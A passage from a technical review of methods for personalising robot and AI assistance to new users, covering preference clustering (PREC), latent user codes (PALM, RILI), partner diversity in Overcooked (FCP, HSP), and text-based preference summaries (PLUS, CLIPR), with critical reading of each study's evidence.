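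The researchers described each type by a table of how likely each action was to follow any other. Their algorithm assigned every demonstration to the table that made it most probable, recalculated each table from the demonstrations assigned to it, and repeated both steps until the assignments stopped changing. This is a "hard" version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with unknown groups. The algorithm found two types. "Safe" people wanted to place all the screws before the robot drilled any, and "efficient" people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was in place. The algorithm then learned a reward for each type.

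The researchers tested this on unseen users by leaving out one person at a time. The type that the algorithm chose from that person's demonstrations matched an expert's label 96.5% of the time. In a second task, the robot inferred the type during the work. It held a large box while a person refinished the sides. As the person moved, the robot updated the probability that they wanted to start on the left or the right, and it turned the box only once one type was probable enough.

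*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Shah, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment with 30 people, which compared the method with having participants specify the robot's actions by hand. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used user types (p < 0.01). In trials where people found it difficult to specify the actions, using types also made the teams significantly more efficient.

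Longer tasks need a better definition of similarity. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) asked people to assemble an IKEA bookcase without telling them what order to work in. The 18 who finished made 32 connections each, which they could have ordered in more than 6 × 10²³ ways. Two people who attach the shelves in different orders may still need the same parts from the robot, so the researchers combined consecutive connections that use the same parts into "events", such as attaching all the shelves. They clustered people into three groups by their order of events, then clustered them again by how they carried out each event, for example whether they attached every shelf on one side first.

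The researchers again left out each person in turn and predicted what the robot should fetch next, if anything, given what that person had done so far.

| What the researchers clustered | Next robot action predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Individual connections | 69.3% |
| Events | 79.6% |
| Events, then the order within each event | 82.0% |

Both improvements were statistically significant (p = 0.004 and p = 0.03). Accuracy dropped for people who did not fit any group, and at points where people who had worked the same way began to work differently.

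In an online version of the task, help based on these predictions cut average completion time by 17% (p = 0.036). The comparison covers only the 52 of 80 recruits who finished every game and question. COVID-19 restrictions prevented a full study with a physical robot, so that test had just two participants, who followed instructions to work in different ways.

### How PREC works

Kim and colleagues' method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), groups users and learns each group's reward at the same time. Users watch one short segment at a time and label it good or bad, instead of comparing two trajectories.

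PREC first trains an encoder on everybody's trajectories, without any labels. The network is trained to predict how the robot's state will change one step later, given its current state and action. Labelling mistakes therefore can't affect the encoder, but it may not represent everything people care about. PREC then freezes the encoder and adds a small reward model for each of K groups.

Let R_k(τ) be the average reward that group k's model gives the steps in segment τ. The model's probability that a group member labels the segment good is σ(R_k(τ)), and its probability for a bad label is 1 − σ(R_k(τ)). To measure how well group k fits user i, PREC multiplies the probabilities of all the labels that the user gave:

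L_ik = Πₘ P(label m of user i | group k).

It then turns these likelihoods into the probability that the user belongs to each group:

γ_ik = ρ_k L_ik / Σⱼ ρⱼ L_ij,

where ρ_k is the group's prior probability. Each user joins the group with the highest γ.

Next, PREC retrains the reward models. If a group has only two or three members, its model can overfit their few labels and cause bad assignments in the next round. PREC reduces this risk with a "leaky" update, which gives each user's labels a weight of 1 in the user's own group and 0.05 in every other group. It alternates between assignment and retraining eight times. Kim and colleagues prove that with fixed priors, neither step can lower the objective PREC maximises, so the objective converges, though the resulting groups may not be the best possible.

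Finally, PREC scores the recorded robot data with each group's reward model and trains one policy per group offline.

### One assignment step

Suppose there are two groups, and their current reward models give these probabilities of a "good" label for three ways of carrying the mug:

| | High path | Wide path | Low path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Group 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

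User A labels only the high path good, and user B labels the wide and low paths good. User C is fussier and labels only the low path good. C's likelihood is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.028 under group 1 and 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098 under group 2. With equal priors, the three users get these assignments:

| User | Likelihood under group 1 | Likelihood under group 2 | γ for group 2 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
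| A | 0.448 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 1 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.392 | 0.97 | 2 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.78 | 2 |

In the update, group 2's model learns from B and C at full weight and from A at 0.05. If the model can fit each path separately, its probability for the wide path falls from 0.8 to 1/2.05 = 0.49, because B likes that path and C doesn't. Its probability for the low path rises from 0.7 to 2/2.05 = 0.98, so the group's policy switches from the wide path to the low one. B slightly prefers the wide path but labelled both paths good, so the data don't contain that preference.

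With more labels, γ gets very close to 0 or 1. If one group's model gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.7 and another group's model gives them 0.6, then after 50 labels the first group's likelihood is about 2,200 times higher. Its γ is above 0.999, even though neither model predicts the user's labels especially well. A high γ shows only that one group fits better than the others, so a robot should also check how well the chosen group predicts the user's labels.

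### What the PREC experiments tested

Kim and colleagues used four simulated walking robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d). For each robot, they created 30 simulated users who put different weights on three features. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the features were stable posture, consistent direction and keeping to a target speed. For Hopper and Walker2d, they were energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait. Each feature ranged from 0 to 1, and each user's weights were never negative and added up to 1. A user labelled a segment good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5.

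None of these tests included an unseen user, because the researchers measured how well the policies served the same 30 users whose labels had trained the reward models. One could place a new user in a group by calculating γ from a few of their labels, without retraining anything, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. The older screw and bookcase studies provide better evidence on this point.

The researchers judged the groups against the users' true weights using the silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b). Here a is a user's average distance from the rest of their own group, and b is their average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a negative score means the user is closer to another group. The table shows averages across the four robots, with 50 labels per user.

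| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Train a network for each user, then cluster | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Fit each user's weights on the true features, then cluster | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With five groups, PREC did much better than the alternatives, including one that received the exact features that defined the users. Estimating each user separately from 50 labels was probably too unreliable to tell five groups apart. With two groups, PREC's lead was small, and on Walker2d it scored slightly below the method that had the true features.

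### Three measures of social welfare

The groups are useful only if their policies suit the people in them. Kim and colleagues define a user's utility as the weighted score, from 0 to 1, of the trajectories that their group's policy produces. They summarise the 30 utilities in three ways:

- Utilitarian welfare is the average utility.
- Egalitarian welfare is the average utility of the worst-off 30%, which here means nine users.
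- Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the utilities, which is lower when they are unequal.

For example, utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as three utilities of 0.7, but their Nash welfare is 0.62 instead of 0.70. Egalitarian welfare often means the utility of the worst-off person. Averaging over nine users could hide one whom the robot serves very badly.

With clean labels, PREC with three or five groups scored highest on all three measures for all four robots. It beat a pooled reward, a separate reward for each user and a version of VPL adapted to good/bad labels. These results largely held when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels. The noise included accidental reversals, missing labels and extra attention to the end of a segment.

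Differences in strictness could cause more trouble than this noise. All the simulated users had the same threshold of 0.5 for a good label. Two real people might want the same gait, but one might call most attempts good and the other most of them bad. PREC could put them in different groups, because its reward models have no term for how strict a person is.

Kim and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Each cell below gives utilitarian welfare, then egalitarian welfare, averaged over PREC with two, three and five groups.

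| Robot | Full PREC | No leak | Ordinary encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798, 0.574 | 0.790, 0.565 | 0.784, 0.545 |
| Ant | 0.468, 0.165 | 0.436, 0.146 | 0.417, 0.141 |
| Hopper | 0.766, 0.585 | 0.747, 0.553 | 0.643, 0.510 |
| Walker2d | 0.577, 0.481 | 0.551, 0.364 | 0.512, 0.425 |

The encoder trained without labels made the biggest difference on Hopper. The leak usually had a small effect, but it helped the worst-off users of Walker2d considerably. On Ant, the worst-off users averaged only 0.165 even with full PREC, so a policy for each group can still serve many people badly.

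PREC's advantage over individual policies also depends on each user giving few labels. On Hopper, it did much better than individual rewards when each user gave between 10 and 50 labels. With 500 labels per user, individual rewards gave the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. At three to five seconds each, 500 labels would take 25 to 42 minutes, which many people might accept for an exoskeleton they wear every day. For them, the main reason to group users would be that fewer policies need validating.

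### Users who fit no group well

How much a new user loses by falling between two groups depends on their reward. When rewards have the form w · φ(τ), a nearby group's policy is often almost as good as a personal one. The loss can be much larger for a user who wants a particular speed. Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, simulated up to 1,000 such users. Each user's reward fell to zero when the robot's speed differed from their target by more than 5% of the full speed range. A policy that holds one speed can therefore satisfy users across at most a tenth of the range, and five such policies can cover at most half.

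Keeping the set of policies small lets a new user try them all and choose one. If the user dislikes them all, the robot needs information about that particular person. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (2021) investigates having each worker first do a specially designed stand-in task. The robot would then apply the preferences the worker showed, such as leaving the hardest steps until last, to the real assembly.

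PREC can fail to give a minority its own group, because it forms groups by adding up how well the reward models predict everyone's labels. Suppose there can be only two groups, and 27 users differ slightly about speed while three others want a completely different gait. Compared with a single group, giving the three their own reward model might raise the log probability of each of their labels by 0.8. Splitting the 27 into slow and fast groups might raise it by only 0.1 for each of theirs. If everyone gives the same number of labels, splitting the 27 gains more in total (27 × 0.1 = 2.7 against 3 × 0.8 = 2.4), so the three end up grouped with users who want a different gait.

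Even if the three users get their own group, the leak pulls that group's reward towards the majority. The other 27 users have a combined weight of 27 × 0.05 = 1.35, or 31% of the total weight in the group's training. For a group with one member, non-members make up 59% of the weight. A smaller leak would reduce this effect but make the group's model more likely to overfit.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat warn that maximising total welfare can treat some users unfairly, and suggest egalitarian or Nash welfare as alternatives. PREC measures both after training but uses neither to form its groups. A company could instead require a minimum utility for every user and add a policy whenever someone falls below it.

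### How many groups to use

Ivanov and Ben-Porat show that the benefit of adding policies can shrink quickly. In one of their tests, a character on a 5 × 5 grid collects resources for 25 users, each of whom wants a different square visited quickly. A user's reward is 100 minus the length of the trip. A single policy has to visit every square and return, which takes at least 26 moves, so everyone gets at most 74. With 25 policies, the best possible average is 93.6. Their algorithms scored above 85 with three policies and above 90 with ten. Three policies therefore gave more than half of the possible improvement, though only for users who were part of the training.

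Nikolaidis and colleagues let the data decide. They tried between two and ten types and chose the number with the highest value of the Bayesian information criterion,

log-likelihood − (p/2) × log n,

where p is the number of parameters in the model and n is the number of demonstrations. Another type is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameters. A type with one or two members will rarely do so, which means that this rule can also overlook minorities.

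The number of groups also depends on how researchers describe behaviour. Nemlekar and colleagues found three groups when they clustered events, but two when they clustered individual connections in the same demonstrations.

PREC lets the company choose the number of groups, so the company can take the cost of validation into account. A sensible way to choose the number would be to leave some users out of training, assign them to groups using a few labels each, and measure their utility with two, three, five and more policies. If average utility levels off but the utility of the worst-off users keeps rising, the company has to decide whether serving them better is worth the cost of validating another policy.

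## Recognising a new partner from how they move

PREC can place a new user in a group only after that user has labelled some segments, and most of the other methods need answers, demonstrations or clicks from the user. In some tasks, such as scratching an itch or washing an arm, the person moves too, and the robot can use that movement as information. Someone with an itchy forearm, for example, may turn it towards the robot.

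*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses these movements in a method called PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding). It is meant for people with only partial use of their arms. The robot has to work out what a new user needs, such as where they itch, while it is helping them.

### How PALM works

The robot observes its own joint angles, the positions of the person's joints and the forces where they touch. The person's "action" is the change in their pose from one moment to the next. A recurrent network, which carries information forward through time, takes the last four time steps (about a quarter of a second in the scratching task) and converts them into a user code z of four numbers. The policy chooses the robot's next movement from z and the current observation.

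A decoder D also receives z and predicts what the person will do next. Training minimises

‖D(z) − a‖² + c × KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z)).

Here a is the person's actual next action and τ is the recent history. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is the same penalty that VPL applies to codes, with strength c.

The encoder and policy train together, because what the robot does affects how the person responds. The training loss adds a reinforcement-learning term and an imitation term, which trains the policy to act like an expert that knows where the itch is. The imitation term has ten times the weight of each of the others, and He and colleagues found it essential for scratching. After training, the robot needs neither the expert nor a reward.

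PALM can also keep learning with a new user. The robot records 25 attempts, 150 seconds in total, and then takes one to five small training steps on the prediction loss above. This loss compares each prediction with the person's actual next movement, so nobody has to label anything. The policy stays frozen, and only the codes it receives change.

### Predicting actions, rewards or parameters

He and colleagues' simplest task shows why action prediction might help. A robot arm has to move a simulated person to a target whose direction only the person knows. When the robot touches them, they push at 90 degrees to that direction, so a person whose target is east pushes north and one whose target is west pushes south. Suppose the robot starts midway between the two targets and moves the person a little to the north. Both targets are still equally far away, so a reward based on distance is the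 same for both people. But the two people push in opposite directions, so a network has to learn to tell them apart to predict their pushes.

Two earlier methods learn codes by predicting rewards. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced LILI, which uses the robot's previous encounter with a partner to predict the states and rewards of the next one. In one test, two robot arms played air hockey. The opponent aimed away from wherever the other robot had last blocked, and that robot learned to steer the opponent towards shots that were easy to block.

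*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) extended this to partners who react in different ways. Its encoder takes the last four encounters as input, and its decoder predicts only rewards. For a new partner, the robot freezes its policy and retrains the encoder and decoder. It then runs the trajectory from its work with earlier partners that has the highest predicted reward.

Parekh and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm and 18 people. The arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the participant stacked them. The robot's goal was to get a particular tower built, but it never revealed which one. The researchers told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. The robot had practised with simulated partners who built in the first two ways, but not the third. Within 35 towers, it learned to achieve its goal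 with all three groups, and over the last five towers it did significantly better than an earlier method (p < 0.001).

This evidence is useful because few studies in this literature test a robot with real people whose way of building is new to it. But the researchers told these people to build that way, and if the two methods had equal numbers of participants, only three people in each group worked with RILI. The statistical test also seems to count each person's last five towers as separate data points, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

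RILI also needs to observe its reward while it works with the new partner. The tower robot could do this because the goal was its own. A scratching robot couldn't calculate its reward without knowing where the itch was, which is what it is trying to find out.

A third approach gives the robot a description of the user during training. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach to teach a four-legged robot to walk on unfamiliar ground. In simulation, an encoder compresses 17 known physical quantities, such as friction and payload, into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk with these as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement, because a real robot doesn't have direct access to the physical quantities. The real robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure in any trial.

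For people, the engineer has to choose what replaces friction. In one version, He and colleagues used the coordinates of the itch, and in another, an arbitrary label for each training user. Both versions separated the training users. When the test users had itches on an unfamiliar part of the upper arm, PALM placed them near the other upper-arm users, but the RMA versions didn't. Coordinates may be a poor guide to behaviour, because two itches on either side of the elbow could be a few centimetres apart and still make a person move quite differently.

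### Testing PALM on held-out users

All of PALM's users were simulated. In the reaching task, the 36 training users had targets in three quarters of the circle and the 12 test users had targets in the remaining quarter, so the test users also pushed the robot in directions in which no one had pushed it during training.

For scratching, He and colleagues divided the arm into four regions, trained on itches in three of them and tested on the fourth. They created the users by training a simulated person and a robot together, so that they learned to cooperate. They made some users less active by penalising the person's movements. The table gives rewards relative to those of an oracle.

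| Task | PALM, familiar users | Recurrent baseline, familiar users | PALM, out-of-distribution | Recurrent baseline, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Scratching, itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Scratching, itches anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Scratching, three activity levels | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

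PALM did better than the baseline for out-of-distribution users in every task, but it lost almost half of its reward in the reaching task when the targets were unfamiliar. In the hardest scratching task, it scored 0.25 with unfamiliar users, who missed out on most of the possible help. It scored only 0.34 even with familiar users, so the main problem there is that the robot hasn't learned to serve such a varied group, rather than that the users are unfamiliar.

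Other experiments by He and colleagues suggest that action prediction doesn't account for the whole lead. They also trained PALM's network without the prediction loss. In this version, the policy still receives both the code and the current observation, while in the recurrent baseline it receives only the network's memory. All the scores below are for out-of-distribution users.

| Task | Recurrent baseline | PALM without prediction loss | PALM | PALM after adapting to the user |
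|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Scratching, line | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Scratching, whole arm | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Scratching, three activity levels | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The paper gives PALM's score in the last task as 0.25 in one comparison and 0.26 in another. In the reaching task, most of the gain over the baseline came from the prediction loss. In two of the three scratching tasks, the network without that loss did about as well as PALM, so PALM's lead there probably comes mainly from the network's design. Training the encoder first and then freezing it worked much worse than training it with the policy. Out-of-distribution scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.24.

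Adapting to the new user raised the average score in every task, by 0.01 to 0.05. Some of these gains could be chance, since there were only three training runs and standard deviations were as high as 0.13. The gains may also be small because the robot adapts by reducing its error in predicting the user's movements. It can't directly reduce the error in its estimate of the user's code, because the true code is unknown. If a user has a tremor, the encoder could lower its prediction error by learning the tremor's rhythm, which doesn't help locate the itch.

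PALM's lead was smaller in a bathing task, where the robot had to clean a hidden patch on the forearm. The test patches lay in an unfamiliar quarter of the forearm's length. He and colleagues suggest that a robot can do well in this task just by staying in contact with the arm, because the simulated person turns the right part towards it. A user who can't turn their arm would need a robot that finds the patch itself.

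### Practising with many partners

PALM depends on a good set of simulated users to practise with. Much of the research on building such a set uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish, and both get the same score. The agents are characters on a screen, not robots, but they too must work with a stranger and infer that player's plans from movement.

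Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced this test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They showed why self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself, works worse for cooperation than for competition. An opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent in a competitive game such as Go, but a cooperative agent whose plan depends on its partner making the best move can end up with the worst possible result when the partner does something else. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people gave up.

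Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, trained a network to copy them (behavioural cloning), and then trained an agent to work with the copy. They tested it with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the copy scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with simulated partners, and the researchers suspect this is because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

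Recording people is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* with a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). FCP first trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so they settle on different habits. It saves an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent. A final agent then practises with all 96 versions. These no longer learn, so the final agent has to adapt to them.

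In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered the most soups (p < 0.001), and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a copy of human players. When the researchers left untrained and half-trained partners out of the FCP agent's training, deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game with a simulated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random. This suggests that a household robot's training population should include clumsy and inexperienced people as well as people with different tastes.

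### Partners with their own preferences

Every partner in FCP, skilled or not, has trained to maximise the game's score, but real people may want something else. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. In one kitchen, the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns more points per minute. All the FCP partners learned to make onion soup, and the final agent never learned to do anything else. When its partner put tomatoes in the pot, it added onions and ruined the soup.

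Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) gives each practice partner a private reward of the form w · φ. The features φ count events in the game, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and HSP draws the weights w at random. It trains a partner for each set of weights, removes partners that behave too much like the others, and adds some trained to get a high score. The final agent practises with the resulting pool of 36 partners.

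Yu and colleagues tested the agent with copies of human players and with scripts with strong preferences. The table compares it with FCP and with MEP, a variant of FCP that encourages partners to behave differently from one another.

| Test partner | Kitchen | FCP score | MEP score | HSP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of human players | Counter Circuit | 94 | 110 | 107 |
| Script that leaves onions on the counters | Counter Circuit | 64 | 89 | 108 |
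| Script that puts tomatoes in the pot | Many Orders | 283 | 226 | 318 |
| Script that puts tomatoes in the pot | Distant Tomato | 16 | 20 | 278 |

In Counter Circuit, a researcher who tested only with copies of human players would have concluded that HSP was no better than MEP. Yu and colleagues found that the copies covered only a small part of the range of human play, which makes them a weak test of whether an agent can serve people with unusual preferences.

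Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 30, divided between five kitchens, also played with HSP and the other agents. They first played however they liked and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, clearly preferring HSP. They then tried to score as many points as possible. Scores were similar in the two simplest kitchens, but in Many Orders, HSP's teams averaged 383 points and the others between 317 and 324. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, HSP was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, and it still scored about the same as the other agents with people who preferred onions.

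The final HSP agent still tries to maximise the game's score, not its partner's private reward. If the partner insists on tomatoes, the two goals agree, because helping with tomato soup is the best way to score. The goals could conflict if the partner wanted to cook slowly or do everything alone. A personal robot would need to treat these wishes as part of its goal, not just as facts to plan around.

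### Newer methods

Some recent work tries to identify the partner's strategy explicitly, as PALM does. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents TALENTS, which learns a model of partners' strategies and conditions the agent on it. TALENTS earned the highest reward in most kitchens with three populations of simulated partners. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither player can serve a soup alone, an agent simply trained with the whole population did better.

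Other researchers have tried to make the partners more varied. *PopGen* (2026) tests agents with partners who do only part of the job. One fetches dishes and serves soup but never touches an onion, so the agent has to fill the pot. With this partner, the PopGen agent put about five onions in the pot per game, while a self-play agent put in none. With a partner that only filled the pot, the PopGen agent served less than one soup per game, and agents trained by self-play or FCP served none. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agent outperformed earlier ones when paired with simulated humans.

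Tests with people still use short video games, which can show whether an agent gets in the way but not whether someone would want its help every day. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) had 40 participants play one-minute games. Its method also worked well with people, but teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience with the game. In *CooT* (2025), participants played with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

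Research on physical assistance has begun to move from simulated users to real ones. *GenPHRI* (2026) trained scratching and bathing policies on 100 simulated bodies, then ran them with real participants without further training. In one condition, participants moved their arm partway through the scratching, by an amount they chose, although the policy had not trained for this. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) criticises many earlier methods for training with simulated people who barely move. It trains policies with a simulated person who moves in response to the robot, and these policies have had a preliminary real-world trial.

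### People missing from the simulated population

Kumar et al. write that the training range should cover whatever the robot will meet. An engineer can come close to this for a walking robot. Kumar et al. trained theirs with payloads of up to 6 kg and tested it in simulation with up to 7 kg, only slightly outside the range. Nobody knows the equivalent range for people. He et al. describe simulating human variation realistically as an unsolved problem, and they expect PALM to work best for users close to the training population.

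Test partners often come from the same source as the training partners, which hides this problem. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests on a separate population of simulated partners trained by the same procedure, so they are unseen but not clearly out-of-distribution. *Learning to Assist* (2026) goes further by giving simulated care recipients physical limitations that were absent from the caregiver policy's training, and reports that the policy still performs well. But the researchers chose those limitations, and the simulator determined how they affect movement.

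One way to check a population of practice partners is to compare it with what real people do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did this after 25 people had played with its agent, which had practised with partners who followed several different conventions. In 47% of 5,000 situations from the ring-shaped kitchen, one of the conventions explained the person's behaviour with a probability above one half. The other 53% might include people switching between conventions or doing something the population lacked. The agent still scored higher on average than an expert human partner (p = 0.045), so a population may be useful without matching people closely.

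Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing, but real partners change, and the proof doesn't cover a partner who adapts to the agent. The rewards they actually use are narrower still, because they are based only on a list of game events. Simulated users can't have preferences that the researchers left out, so HSP's pool has no partner who dislikes having the other cook nearby, and PALM's has no user who wants gentle pressure.

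Movement can be misleading even when the population is good. For example, a car that copied how the students in Basu and colleagues' study drove would have been too aggressive for many of them. People who can move very little also give the encoder less information, although they may need the most help.

The robot could detect an unfamiliar user from its poor predictions, as it could with preference queries. But PALM has no fallback for such a user, and He and colleagues list the lack of a safety policy among its limitations. This check would also miss a user who moves just like a training user but wants something different, so the robot should ask some questions even when its predictions are good.

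## Describing a new user's preferences in words

User C could tell the robot, "Keep the mug low and away from my laptop." Text like this can replace the numerical user codes of earlier methods. The policy is still π(a | s, z), but z is now a sentence, a summary or a list of rules. The user can write it, or a language model can write it from the user's conversations, past choices or corrections.

Text can help with new users because language models have learned what words like "low" and "fragile" mean from a huge amount of writing. A network trained only on users A and B has no experience with a code for user C, but if C's preferences are described in a sentence, a language model has read many sentences like it. The robot still has to turn that sentence into the right movement.

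### Training a summariser and a reward model together

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUS, a method for chatbots rather than robots. A language model reads a few examples of a user's past choices or conversations and writes a short summary z. The reward model uses this summary, instead of VPL's numerical code, to give each possible reply A a reward r(A, z).

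An ordinary language model can summarise a user's preferences without further training, but it may leave out the details that would help the reward model. In a test with users who wanted to read about either cats or dogs, a summariser without this training described one user as preferring "short, factual information", which doesn't help predict which animal the user would choose.

PLUS therefore trains the summariser by reinforcement learning. The reward for a summary z is log σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)), the log probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the user's choice of A over B. Training alternates between updating the summariser with the reward model frozen and updating the reward model on the summariser's latest summaries.

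Training both the summary writer and the reward model made predictions much more accurate in a test where each simulated user cared about either helpfulness or honesty. PLUS, which trains both, predicted 69.9% of answers correctly with two 3-billion-parameter models. When GPT-4o, a much larger model, wrote the summaries and only the reward model was trained, accuracy was 59.3%, barely above the pooled model's 58.8%. With four qualities instead of two, PLUS led the GPT-4o version by less than two percentage points.

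Nam and colleagues also trained on cat and dog lovers and tested on new users who preferred birds or rabbits.

| Method | Preference accuracy, cats and dogs | Preference accuracy, birds and rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 44.2% | 49.5% |
| VPL | 100% | 44.8% |
| Past choices pasted into the prompt | 100% | 72.5% |
| PLUS with an untrained summariser | 96.2% | 85.8% |
| PLUS | 99.8% | 93.7% |

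VPL learned codes that separated cat lovers from dog lovers but were useless for anyone else. The summaries transferred much better, because "likes rabbits" works the same way as "likes cats". Most of this benefit came simply from using text. The extra gain from training the summariser could be chance, since the last two rows have margins of error of about ten points for birds and rabbits. The test is also easy, because users' past choices make their favourite animal obvious.

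### PLUS with real people

Real people were much harder to predict. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 people from PRISM, the collection of chatbot conversations that Bose and colleagues also used, and tested on 308 others.

| Method | Familiar users, new conversations | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
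| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| Reward model given users' ratings of what they value | 62.6% | 62.3% |

For unseen users, PLUS did worse than the pooled reward, and the best method was distributional preference learning, which doesn't personalise. Nam and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too small for people this varied. Bose and colleagues reported 71% for unseen PRISM users with LoRe, but they filtered the data differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

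A second experiment looks more favourable. Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the summaries of unseen users and compared its replies with its default ones. The personalised replies won 72% of comparisons, and 69% when the experiment used GPT-4.1. However, the winners were chosen by a reward model given the users' ratings of what they value, not by the users themselves. The last row of the table suggests that such a model predicts unseen users' choices poorly.

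Many of the summaries also list preferences that most people share, such as clear explanations and balanced views, so they might improve replies for anybody. Giving GPT-4o another person's summary would show how much of the gain depends on matching the summary to the user.

The summaries were also tested on real people's choices. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting unseen users' preferred replies from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without them. The summaries may therefore have supplied general guidance that the stronger model didn't need.

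### Learning rules through conversation

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which turns a user's answers to questions into written rules. A language model first reads about ten example requests and the actions a robot could take for each, without being told which are right. It looks for preferences that would affect the choice, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks the user up to ten questions. It then writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold; never hot". For each later request, a language model reads the rules and picks an action from a list.

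The table shows how often the chosen action matched the user's preferences, averaged over five language models. GATE, an earlier method, also asks questions but keeps the conversation as it is instead of turning it into rules.

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying objects | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 50.2% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| GATE | 62.3% | 31.4% | 58.8% |
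| CLIPR | 82.6% | 41.6% | 66.3% |
| CLIPR with later corrections | 84.6% | 42.5% | 67.1% |

Rules worked better than the raw conversation in all three tasks. Tidying was still wrong more than half the time, perhaps because ten questions can't cover where a person keeps hundreds of objects.

These numbers are weak evidence about differences between users. The kitchen dataset originally contained answers from several annotators who disagreed, and Hyk and Saisubramanian replaced them with the answers of one invented person who follows 57 rules. The fetching answers also come from a single set of preferences. The paper's out-of-distribution tests cover new tasks, not new users.

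Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who answered up to five questions. In situations similar to the examples, CLIPR with corrections chose correctly 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%. In new kinds of situation, the figures were 87.3% and 85.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new situations were also easier, as language models with no information about the user got 78% of them right in a separate test, compared with 53% of the familiar ones.

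About 94% of participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. But the study used a fixed preference profile across the methods and labelled one action as correct in each situation, so it is a weak test of how well CLIPR serves people with different preferences.

The version with corrections keeps track of its accuracy and asks another question when

average past accuracy − latest accuracy > 1.5 × standard deviation of past accuracy.

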